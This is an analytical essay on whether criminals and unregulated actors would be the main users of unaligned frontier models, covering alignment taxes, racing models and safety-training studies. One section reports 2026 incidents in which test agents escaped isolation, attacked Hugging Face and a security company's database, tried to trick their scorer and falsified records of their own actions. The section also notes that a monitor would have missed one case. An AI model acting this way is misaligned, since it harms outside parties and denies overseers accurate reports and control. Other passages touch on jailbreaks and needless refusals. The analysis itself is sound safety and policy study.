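# Whether criminal and unregulated actors would be the main users of unaligned frontier models

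## What does the claim say, and what is an "unaligned" model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on making explosives, and many add filters that check what users type and what the model answers. The training and the filters together are the model's safeguards. Developers spend money and time on these safeguards, which sometimes block harmless requests.

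Some people expect that most individuals, companies and governments would accept a modest disadvantage of this kind in exchange for a safer model. They think the only remaining users of "unaligned" models would be criminals, along with groups and states that the law can't effectively reach. If they are right, a government could crack down on unaligned models much as it does on forged passports, with little loss to law-abiding users. If they are wrong, the same policy would harm many ordinary users, or would miss dangers that arise in ordinary use.

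How easily a user can escape the safeguards depends on how the developer releases the model. A closed model runs on the developer's computers, and users reach it through a service where the developer can watch for abuse and cut people off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns input into output. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machine and change it. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the US broadcaster NPR, describes how people alter the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. This used to take time and deep expertise, but according to the story it had become far easier in the months before May 2026. The result is usually called an "uncensored" model, and its original developer cannot see what anyone does with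 it.

### Two propositions

The claim has two parts. The first is that most actors would accept a safety premium, meaning the extra money, lost performance or refused uses that come with choosing a safer model over an equally capable unaligned one. The second is that the remaining demand, for fully unaligned models, is illicit, meaning that it comes from criminals or from unregulated actors (any person, group or state that no effective law or contract binds to safety rules). The second part is much stronger, because it also rules out lawful demand from people who accept the premium elsewhere. For example, a novelist who gladly pays for a safe model at work but keeps an uncensored one on a laptop at home would count against the second part but not the first.

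No writer appears to have defended both propositions together in print. Alignment researchers have supplied most of the case for the premium. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) points out that a raw language model, trained only to continue text, is close to useless for most paid work. It adds that developers make the model valuable by constraining it, and that people are "very willing to trade off capability and generalizability for reliability in practice". Holden Karnofsky, who works at the AI company Anthropic, makes a related argument about developers in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025. He thinks a company can gain large safety benefits with very little sacrifice, and that rivals will copy measures that require so little.

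The same interview contains a reason for doubt. Karnofsky says too many AI companies do not believe in the risks, or perhaps do not care, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out of the race. He rejects the idea that all of them wish they could slow down and are only afraid of losing to one another. If he is right, reluctance to make sacrifices for safety extends beyond criminals to lawful businesses with investors and customers, at least among those who build the models.

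Security writers make the case for the proposition about illicit demand. Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-research group, calls uncensored models "perfectly suited for cybercriminal usage". The Strategist's *Uncensored AI models pose an urgent risk to global security* (2025), an article from an Australian defence think tank, treats them chiefly as a force multiplier for people with bad intentions. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an academic paper, defines an uncensored model by the harmful material it can produce, including scams and malware.

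These writers give good reasons to think that criminals want uncensored models. But the claim depends on the converse, that the people who want uncensored models are criminals, and none of the three shows this. The Strategist concedes that once a model runs offline, it is often impossible to tell academic research from crime or extremism. Michigan Public quotes a security executive and a counterterrorism researcher who both see legitimate uses, including security research and police simulations of possible terrorist attacks.

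The word "fully" also matters, because some people may use a fully unaligned model when they only want fewer refusals. The NPR story mentions users of mainstream chatbots who complain that the chatbots refuse innocuous requests. Presumably most of them have no particular wish for a model that refuses nothing, but if the easiest way to avoid these refusals is to download a model with all its safeguards removed, some of them will do so.

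### The safety premium

Alignment researchers usually call the premium the "alignment tax" or "safety tax". LessWrong, a discussion site where many of them publish, defines it as the extra money, developer time or computing power that an aligned system takes compared with an unaligned one, plus any performance lost. At one extreme, the tax is zero and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the other, aligning the system destroys all of its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no system. The site's editors expect the real tax to fall somewhere between.

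The idea of an alignment tax goes back at least to 2017. *Alignment tax*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a site of the effective altruism movement, lists an essay from that year by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the development time that alignment would add. The entry also credits Paul Christiano, who once ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, with the distinction that most later writers use, between paying the tax and reducing it. Christiano drew it in a 2019 conference talk, which he posted as *AI alignment landscape* and which also circulates as *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano 2020). Paying the tax means that companies and governments are willing to bear the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. Reducing it means either researching kinds of algorithm that are already easier to align or finding ways to align the existing kinds without losing much.

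The alignment tax can even be negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* considers techniques that would make a model more capable while steering it away from dangerous behaviour. In the best imaginable case, every competitor would have to adopt them to keep up. Lawful actors would then choose the safer model on performance alone, and the claim would not depend on anyone's willingness to accept an alignment tax.

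Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made the concept easier to measure in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Leike distinguishes between lost performance, development costs and delays before release, and proposes measuring lost performance in computing power. If an aligned model needs T per cent more computing power at the time of use to match an unaligned model on a task, its performance tax on that task is T per cent. For example, a model that must always write two answers and keep the better one to match its rival has a tax of 100 per cent. Leike also counts refusing legitimate requests as lost performance. Customers notice lost performance directly, but they notice development costs and delays only through prices and release dates.

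In Christiano's scheme, the developer or deployer mainly pays, and the money buys a system that tries to do what its operators want. The claim about criminals extends the concept by treating every user as a possible payer and counting refusals among the things the premium buys. Whether people would pay for refusals is a separate question from whether they would pay for a model that does as they ask, but the word "unaligned" makes the two easy to confuse.

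### Three meanings of "unaligned"

In the first meaning, an unaligned model is an open-weight model that refused some requests until a later user altered it to remove its safeguards.

In the second meaning, the model never had safeguards. This covers base models, which have been trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants, and helpful-only models, which developers train to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. An early version of GPT-4 was a helpful-only model, though nobody has suggested that OpenAI meant to release it. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, recount that OpenAI trained GPT-4 first to be as helpful as possible and only afterwards to be harmless. A tester of the early version, posing as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, received a suggestion to assassinate leading figures in the field, with names and reasons.

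Christiano uses the third meaning. In an interview with Filan (2021), he calls a system aligned if it is trying to do what we want, and misaligned if it is not. A misaligned model in this sense does not reliably pursue what its own user or developer intends. It might fake results to earn a good evaluation or, in the extreme case that worries Christiano most, join other systems to take control from people.

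A fraudster who needs a thousand convincing emails would do well with either a model whose safeguards have been removed or a helpful-only model. A base model would work less well because it isn't trained to help users. A misaligned model would cause him problems, possibly serious ones, because he needs a tool that follows his instructions and reports its results truthfully. Almost nobody wants a misaligned model except researchers who deliberately build one to study it.

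Cisco Talos treats these meanings as one: "Uncensored LLMs are unaligned models that operate without the constraints of guardrails." (An LLM, or large language model, is an AI model that produces text.) This fits Talos's own definition of alignment as training that makes a model's output consistent with human values and ethics. By Christiano's definition, though, the uncensored model that writes the fraudster's emails may be well aligned with the fraudster. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem": if the person a system serves wants to misuse it, making the system more aligned with that person does more harm. Their own definition refers to what the developer intended, and the altered model departs from the intentions of the company that trained it while conforming to those of whoever altered it.

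The meaning of "unaligned" matters because the evidence changes with it. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, to base models of similar size. Those customers liked a model that tried to help them, but Leike adds that the comparison leaves out content restrictions. The result therefore doesn't show that lawful users will put up with refusals, and it supports the safety premium less than it first appears to. The evidence on restrictions seems to point the other way. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative limits, and two rivals with fewer limits were more widely adopted, though Leike cautions that the products also differed in other respects.

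A second confusion is between wanting a model and using one. If "unaligned" means misaligned, hardly any lawful company wants such a model, but we can't infer much from that about who will end up with one. Christiano compares a poorly aligned system to an employee who cares only about good performance reviews. Such an employee can still do a lot of useful work. When the employer catches some misconduct, it can judge performance over a longer period, and the visible problem goes away while the motive stays. Christiano therefore expects, in the bad case, a fairly long time in which poorly aligned systems add a lot of value. Their users would be ordinary firms and governments, most of them unaware that anything was wrong. So for misaligned models, the claim is probably wrong about who would use them, even though it is nearly a truism about what people want.

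The remedies also differ, because research that makes a model follow its user's intentions more faithfully reduces misalignment but does nothing to stop a user whose intentions are criminal. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, argue more generally that work that promotes alignment under one conception can be counterproductive under another. They distinguish a system that reliably does its task, a system that does not create or worsen harmful social trends, and a system that does not pursue undesirable effects of its own, up to and including a takeover. One of their examples is the effort to stop models from making things up, which helps against misinformation but also makes the systems more competent, so people who fear a takeover may object to it. By these standards, an uncensored model that writes excellent scam emails does its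 task well but worsens a harmful social trend, and its lack of refusals is little evidence of whether it pursues undesirable effects of its own.

The claim is most worth testing for models with safeguards removed and for helpful-only models, because their users can knowingly choose to go without safeguards. Much of the harm from that choice may fall on other people.

### Most of the people, most of the use, or most of the harm

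"Main users" is also ambiguous. It could mean that criminals and unregulated actors are most of the people who use unaligned models, that they account for most of the use, or that they cause most of the harm. These shares can differ widely. In an invented example, 100 people run the same uncensored model, and five of them are fraudsters. The other 95 each send it ten requests a day, while the fraudsters have automated their work and send 1,000 each. Criminals are then 5 per cent of the people and account for about 84 per cent of the use, and they may well be responsible for nearly all of the harm.

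The available evidence does not fit any of these readings neatly. The Strategist reports that people have downloaded uncensored models millions of times, but download counts don't measure how many people use the models or how many requests they make. One enthusiast may download twenty models and never open most of them, while a gang may download one and run it for a year. Most use goes unobserved because the models run on private machines. Harm is better documented, in police files and victims' reports, but these seldom record which model the offender used.

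The reading about harm is also nearly true by definition. If "harm" means fraud, extortion and attacks, criminals naturally cause most of it. Who causes most of it is an open question only if harm also includes what lawful users cause by accident or do to themselves, as when a compliant chatbot encourages an isolated person in a dangerous plan. Showing that criminals cause most of the harm would not show that they are most of the users, and a policy of restricting the models for everyone depends on both.

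### How many unaligned models are at the frontier?

The remaining difficulty is the word "frontier". People make unaligned models by removing the safeguards from open-weight models, and the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, according to the International AI Safety Report, which Michigan Public cites. Developers have helpful-only versions of frontier models, such as the early GPT-4, but keep them under their own control. Few publicly available models are therefore both unaligned and at the frontier. An ordinary person or criminal can download roughly the equivalent of an uncensored frontier model from some months earlier, which is still very capable and improves as open-weight models do.

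An offender who wants the newest capabilities has to use a closed model that still has its safeguards and try to get past them with a jailbreak, a prompt that makes the model answer requests it should refuse. Cisco Talos finds that many offenders do this. Large uncensored models need more computing power than many of them have, and some of the chatbots sold to criminals are scams.

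## When is it in an actor's interest to choose the safer model?

An actor who chooses the safer model pays the safety premium. An actor who chooses the unaligned one runs a higher risk of doing harm, although the harm may fall on somebody else. The rule below puts these costs on one scale. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured all its terms for real users. An actor does better with the safer model when:

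(premium × value of the work) + (value of refused uses) < (share of the harm the actor bears) × (extra expected harm of the unaligned model)

The premium is a percentage of the value of the work. It covers only money and performance, because a separate term covers refused uses. The extra expected harm is the additional harm the unaligned model would cause to anyone, weighted by its probability.

Suppose a firm does $1,000,000 of work with AI in a year and wants nothing that the safer model would refuse. If the safer model carries a 2 per cent premium, choosing it costs the firm $20,000. Suppose the unaligned model adds a one-in-twenty chance of a $2 million accident, which is $100,000 of expected harm. The firm should pay the premium if it would bear more than a fifth of that harm, through compensation, repairs and lost customers. Its expected loss would be $50,000 if it bore half the harm,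 but only $10,000 if it bore a tenth, in which case it would save money by using the unaligned model. The table adds two people, also with invented figures.

| Actor | Cost of the premium | Value of refused uses | Extra expected harm | Share the actor bears | Harm the actor bears | Better choice for the actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, bearing half the harm | $20,000 | $0 | $100,000 | 50% | $50,000 | Safer model |
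| Firm, bearing a tenth | $20,000 | $0 | $100,000 | 10% | $10,000 | Unaligned model |
| Fraudster | $0 | $50,000 | $500,000 | 1% | $5,000 | Unaligned model |
| Novelist at home | $20 | $300 | $100 | 100% | $100 | Unaligned model |

The fraudster wants a model for the things that a safer model refuses to do, so a lower premium would not persuade him to choose the safer one. His victims bear nearly all the harm, and his 1 per cent share represents the chance that the police catch him. He would choose the safer model only if his share rose above 10 per cent. The novelist writes violent scenes that the safer model won't help with. She already bears all the small extra harm, perhaps some bad advice, so making users pay for the harm they cause would not change her choice. It isn't clear that her choice should change, since by these figures she gains more than anybody loses.

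Most lawful actors will choose the safer model only if enough of the harm from a less safe one would fall on them. They also have to be able to tell which model is safer. And competitors who don't pay extra for safety must not be able to take so much business that nobody else can afford to keep paying for it.

### Harm that falls on other people

The most common reason to expect lawful firms to choose a less safe model is external harm, which falls on people other than the one who chose the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI-made intimate images of people who never consented to them, where the victims suffer psychological and social harm that isn't reflected in the cost of developing the product. A firm may also never receive a complaint about a model that makes a million people's lives slightly worse. According to the report, private actors have less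 reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

When a firm bears the consequences of accidents, competition can favour safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer relations. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the supplier's does not. The supplier first decides how much to invest in safety and then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency can add its own safety training before competing for customers.

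In this model the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others. The supplier may invest too little, because its fees capture only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies. Tsoy also finds that a legal minimum raises safety investment, though a strict one cuts profits and might drive the supplier out of the market.

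So a company that puts a chatbot in front of its own customers may well behave as the claim predicts. But Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophes and models only accidents that cost the firm money. If someone uses the chatbot to defraud a stranger, that stranger is in neither group of customers.

When a developer bears only part of the harm it causes, a partial improvement in safety can also be worse than none. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley" problem. Suppose a developer would earn $30,000 by releasing a system that does $100,000 of expected harm, of which the developer bears half. Its $50,000 share of the harm exceeds its earnings, so it doesn't release the system. Better alignment then halves the harm. The developer's share falls to $25,000, so it releases the system, which does $50,000 of expected harm in total. These figures are invented and leave out any benefit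 to customers. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing as one remedy, since a regulator could then block a release that would be profitable for the developer.

### Safety that buyers cannot see

The rule assumes that the actor knows how much extra harm to expect, but most buyers don't. In economists' standard account of this problem, the "market for lemons", sellers of good used cars struggle to get a fair price because buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones.

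*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this with AI systems. In each of ten rounds, participants could do a task themselves, such as judging whether a hotel review was fake, or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Participants with no information about quality used AI too little when few of the systems were poor and too much when many were, and they learned little from round to round. Telling participants each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped them avoid the poor systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor ones. Those with full information avoided the poor systems but handed over only about 58 per cent of their predictions, even though the good systems were right 90 per cent of the time.

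The experiment covers accuracy, but safety is probably harder to judge. A buyer can check fifty answers in an afternoon, but a model that does something destructive once in 100,000 tasks will look safe in any trial the buyer can afford. Sellers have little reason to help because they gain by publishing favourable information and hiding the rest, as Erlei and colleagues note. A buyer willing to pay 2 per cent for a safer model may therefore get a less safe one, or pay for a difference that doesn't exist.

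### The break-ins of 2026

The companies that build the models can also misjudge them, as became clear in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the platform where developers share AI models.

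Many of these agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. They looked for a way to trick the program that scored them, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Some recognised that the attack lay outside their task and joined in anyway. They also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records METR's investigators evaluated contained some successful small-scale falsification.

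OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release. The agents gained nothing, because they were trying to evade a check that OpenAI's scoring program did not perform. In late May, one team at the company saw an agent using an improvised message board, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how extensive this was. The alert that led to the discovery came on July 19, eight days after agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

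Anthropic found four incidents of its own, all in security exercises that one outside partner had built. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise and attacked it.

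At first Anthropic treated these cases as closer to operational failures, since the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it thought instead that the models tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were reckless about the harm they might do. When its researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. A newer type of monitor, later tested on the Mythos 5 case, would have missed it because it relied on the model's written reasoning and classified the situation as one where nothing real was at stake.

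If "unaligned" means misaligned, then lawful companies are already users of unaligned frontier models, and the best-documented ones. Neither company wanted such a model, and both were far better able to detect the problem than any customer is. A lawful government body has had the same experience. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

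The incidents are weaker evidence about everyday use. The agents were working on hacking exercises, and the companies had reduced or switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. But this testing is also a small counterexample to the idea that only criminals want a frontier model without safeguards, since people who test models for danger need to run them that way.

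Much of the harm fell on outsiders, but agents also took over a research cluster at OpenAI, and the company had to quarantine the model and delay some of its largest training runs. OpenAI says it is now putting significantly more computing power into monitoring. Under the rule, a firm should respond this way when it raises its estimate of the harm and finds that it bears a fair part of it, though OpenAI learned this only after the event.

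### How rivals can compete the premium away

The example so far assumes that the firm pays its $20,000 premium and keeps all its customers. Suppose instead that a rival doesn't pay the premium, offers a slightly cheaper or better service, and takes a tenth of the firm's work. The safer model then costs the firm $100,000 in lost work and $18,000 in premium on the rest. The $118,000 total is more than the $100,000 of expected harm, so the firm would do better with the unaligned model even if it bore all the harm itself.

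The best-known formal version of this argument concerns developers, who decide what everyone else can buy. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

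In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut raises the probability of disaster by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. Gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ ≥ en.

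With μ = 1, for example, two teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster (e = 1) run a 50 per cent risk of disaster, and five such teams run an 80 per cent risk. If the two teams are only half as hostile (e = 0.5), the risk disappears. When μ is large, skill decides the race and skimping on safety gains little. As μ approaches zero, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

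The teams in this model cut safety because a rival might win if they don't, even though none of them is a criminal or prefers a disaster to any other outcome. If the model describes the real race well, buyers' willingness to pay a premium for safer AI hardly matters, because no developer will be offering it.

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* whether breakthroughs in AI safety will always lead to safer systems. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* why they might not. A breakthrough lets a company build an equally powerful system with less risk, or a more powerful one with the same risk as before. With rivals close behind, the company may choose the extra power. Economists call this risk compensation, and people do something similar when they drive faster because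 they are wearing seat belts.

The benefit of a safety improvement remains if companies are already close to the highest performance they can practically reach, because they can trade little of it for more performance. Modeling Cooperation therefore finds, oddly, that a small safety improvement may do more good among reckless companies, which are already near that limit, than among fairly careful ones with room to speed up.

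An actor's choice depends heavily on how much a small lead is worth. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races between states are usually more dangerous when small leads in performance greatly increase the chance of victory. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) concludes that subsidies that help weaker developers catch up encourage developers to cut corners if safety greatly reduces performance. If safety reduces performance only slightly, they stay safe even when they are evenly matched. Falling behind does not always make a state reckless, either. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that trails a moderately hostile rival avoids a risky technology unless it catches up.

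*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence of how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs and chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The main analysis covers 338 people.

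Participants often chose the unsafe option, even in the 90 per cent version. Their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices, and raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference. The best predictor was whether the opponent had just chosen the unsafe option, and players who were behind also tended to choose it more often. These patterns come from an exploratory analysis done after the preregistered hypotheses failed, so they need to be replicated. Players in this game bore all the risk of their own choices, so if the result holds outside the laboratory, making actors bear the harm they cause may not be enough to make them choose the safer model while they are afraid of losing.

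### Replies to the racing argument

Most markets are not winner-take-all. A firm whose chatbot is slightly slower than a competitor's loses some customers but keeps the rest, and an industry with a few large sellers can usually absorb costs that firms could not bear under perfect competition. Governments can also impose the same safety costs on every firm, which removes the rival's advantage. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) treats responsible development as a collective action problem, in which each company would be better off if all of them kept to a decent standard. If that is right, companies have their own reason to support common rules.

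Even in a pure race, developers may hold back if a disaster would ruin them all. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and can each speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances steadily, and whenever the leading firm's capability runs ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When this hazard is low, racing is stable but restraint is not. At intermediate levels both are stable, and which one prevails depends on what each firm expects of the other. When the hazard is high, only restraint is stable.

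The newer model contradicts the older one on whether information makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that it makes the race more dangerous. If both of the bitter rivals in the example know exactly how capable each of them is, the risk rises from 50 to about 67 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. The findings probably differ because each team in the older model sets its safety level only once, while a firm in the newer model can speed up if it sees its rival doing so, and the prospect of this discourages cheating. Real developers make such decisions continually, so the newer assumption seems more realistic.

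*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a less hopeful conclusion. Each of the three laboratories in its model considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates, but gets the full benefit of its improved chance of winning. They get through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. The probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent when they race and about 4 per cent under the rule. Gan takes the 75 per cent from a published scenario and does not offer it as an estimate, so the comparison matters more than either figure.

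The contest for first place accounts for about 65 per cent of the gap, averaged over two methods of calculation, and external harm accounts for the rest. With a lower starting risk of 25 per cent, the contest's share drops to 44 per cent. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule for all laboratories, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does nothing to slow the race.

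Another reply is that making a model safer often makes it more useful too, an effect called a negative alignment tax. Guest and colleagues add that companies already have strong reasons to do alignment work of this kind. The incentive is strongest for faults that customers notice, such as invented facts or ignored instructions. It is weaker for faults that stay hidden, and there is hardly any incentive to train refusals, which protect people other than the customer. Some traits that customers value can also be dangerous. OpenAI lists the agents' persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes of the July break-in, and persistence is presumably much of what people want from an agent that works unsupervised. How large the premium is in practice, and whether buyers pay it, would have to be measured.

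The premium also need not apply to every action. If one action in a thousand could do serious damage, and checking that action properly makes it a hundred times as expensive, the total bill rises by about 10 per cent. A firm that spends $50,000 on running its models to do $1,000,000 of work would pay about $5,000 more, or half a per cent of the value of the work. Companies already treat people this way when they give a few trusted employees access to the bank account and make everyone else send in a request. But it is hard to know in advance which actions could do serious damage. In July 2026 OpenAI was running security tests of a new and very capable model with fewer safeguards than it applied to its public products, although such tests now look like obvious candidates for extra checks.

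## How much does safety cost today, and do buyers pay for it?

Researchers usually measure how much performance a model loses to safety training by giving it the same exam before and after. If it scores 63 per cent before and 56 per cent after, it has lost 7 points. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on reasoning models (models that write out a long chain of working before they answer), counts such a drop in reasoning performance as the safety tax, and sets the tax at zero if performance stays level or rises. The tax therefore can't be negative, so a method that made a model both safer and better at reasoning would get the same zero as one that only made it safer.

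### What safety training does to a model's abilities

Askell and colleagues (2021) were the first to study whether safety training may leave a model weaker than the raw model it came from, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues, who built OpenAI's InstructGPT, reported that their training lowered scores on some standard tests, and that mixing ordinary text back into the training recovered much of the loss. In the same year Anthropic found that models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (weights) lost ability, while large ones gained some, according to a passage quoted in *The case for a negative alignment tax*. This suggested that the loss might disappear as models grew.

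*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how safety training affects three public reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each. The researchers trained the models on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, using two sets of refusals. In one set the model thinks briefly, in fixed words, before declining, and in the other it reasons at length first. They then tested each model on 1,000 new harmful questions and on hard exams, including GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions.

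On the main model, the short refusals cut the share of harmful answers from 60.4 to 0.8 per cent. But they also cut average accuracy over three exams from 63.4 to 32.5 per cent, lower than the model scored before it was trained to reason. The long refusals lowered accuracy only to 56.3 per cent, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8 per cent of the questions. The table gives the GPQA results for all three models, with the main one as model A.

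| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA accuracy before safety training | 58.6% | 55.6% | 49.5% |
| GPQA accuracy after short refusals | 35.4% | 40.4% | 34.9% |
| GPQA accuracy after long refusals | 51.5% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| Harmful answers before safety training | 60.4% | 50.7% | 29.5% |
| Harmful answers after short refusals | 0.8% | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| Harmful answers after long refusals | 30.8% | 42.1% | 30.5% |

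Training on the long refusals lowered model C's accuracy by 8 points and made it no safer. Model B lost only one point. Huang and colleagues suspect that model B lost less because a closely related model wrote the long refusals, so the training data resembled what model B would have written itself.

These losses came from a crude form of safety training. It took less than 15 minutes on eight processors and used only harmful questions, so the models got no practice at anything else while they learned to refuse. Commercial developers can do better. DeepSeek, for example, describes a final stage of training for its R1 model that works on helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. Also, one of the three exams has only 30 questions, so eight more wrong answers lower the score by 27 points. The researchers who created the long refusals had reported that training on them improved some reasoning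 scores, a result that Huang and colleagues could not reproduce.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the capability lost to safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* describes one group that froze the weights most important to reasoning during safety training, and another that got a better trade-off between safety and capability by using examples with shorter reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such remedies help but that a slight loss remains. The method in *SAVeR²* aims to eliminate the remaining loss. It teaches the model to reason about safety, then picks practice questions of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards answers whose quality can be verified. A careful developer in 2026 probably loses far less capability than the table suggests,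 but perhaps still loses some.

Huang and colleagues also tested the ordinary model on which all three reasoning models were built. It gave harmful answers to 16.7 per cent of the questions, a smaller share than any of the reasoning models did before their safety training. Their developers wanted models that were better at solving problems, and weakened the safeguards as a side effect. Some models with weak safeguards are therefore unintended results of lawful work, which complicates the idea that only criminals have a use for them.

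### When the unaligned version is the worse one

Removing safeguards can also reduce a model's performance. One test compared a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model with an altered version that no longer refused requests and had been downloaded more than 200,000 times. On MMLU, an exam on subjects from mathematics to medicine, the altered version scored 83.8 per cent and the original 84.4. The altered version did slightly better in one group of subjects, so the overall difference may be noise. The drop was clearer on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that each have a popular but wrong answer. In the test's simplest form, the score fell from 40.3 to 34.5 per cent, or 47 fewer correct answers out of 817.

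It is unclear why the damage was worse on TruthfulQA. The weights that produce refusals also affect other behavior, so changing them can have side effects. The alteration may also have made the model more agreeable in general, and therefore more likely to repeat what most people believe. Whoever published the altered version described it as crude, so some of the loss may come from poor workmanship.

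Poor workmanship may also explain part of what Huang and colleagues found. They added refusals hastily, and their models got worse at science. When someone else hastily removed refusals from a model, it got worse at avoiding common myths. In both cases, the version that did worse had been through an extra round of rough alteration. We can't infer much from either result about a developer who trains a model to be capable and safe at the same time.

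For someone choosing between the original and the altered version, though, the premium on these tests is zero or negative, so buyers who only want a cheaper or better tool have no reason to choose the altered one. That leaves buyers who want uses the original refuses, whether lawful or not, like the novelist and the fraudster in the earlier example. This supports the first half of the claim, but it doesn't show that the remaining users are criminals.

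*The case for a negative alignment tax* finds the same pattern among developers. Its main example is training on human ratings, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. All the leading developers use this method, including some that seem to care little about safety, because it makes models more useful as well as less toxic. The essay also cites OpenAI's o1 models of 2024, which reason before they answer and did about four times as well as earlier models on a demanding jailbreak test. Learning to reason made Huang and colleagues' models less safe, however, presumably because they were not given safety training alongside the reasoning problems.

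A reader of the essay objected that human raters reward answers both for being helpful and for being harmless. If they rewarded only helpfulness, the model would probably lose no ability and might gain some. The objection seems right, because the gain from training on human ratings comes from teaching a model to do what people ask, and a helpful-only model would keep nearly all of it. As with InstructGPT's customers, a preference for a model that is both helpful and harmless isn't evidence of a willingness to pay for refusals.

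### Needless refusals

Refusing harmless requests makes a model less useful, but exam scores mostly don't measure this. People also disagree about which requests are harmless. Huang and colleagues, for example, treat a request for the Spanish equivalent of a common English swear word as harmful. By their standard a good model refuses, but a translator would call that refusal a defect. After training on the long refusals, their main model neither refused nor found the right word, so the user got a worse answer with no gain in safety.

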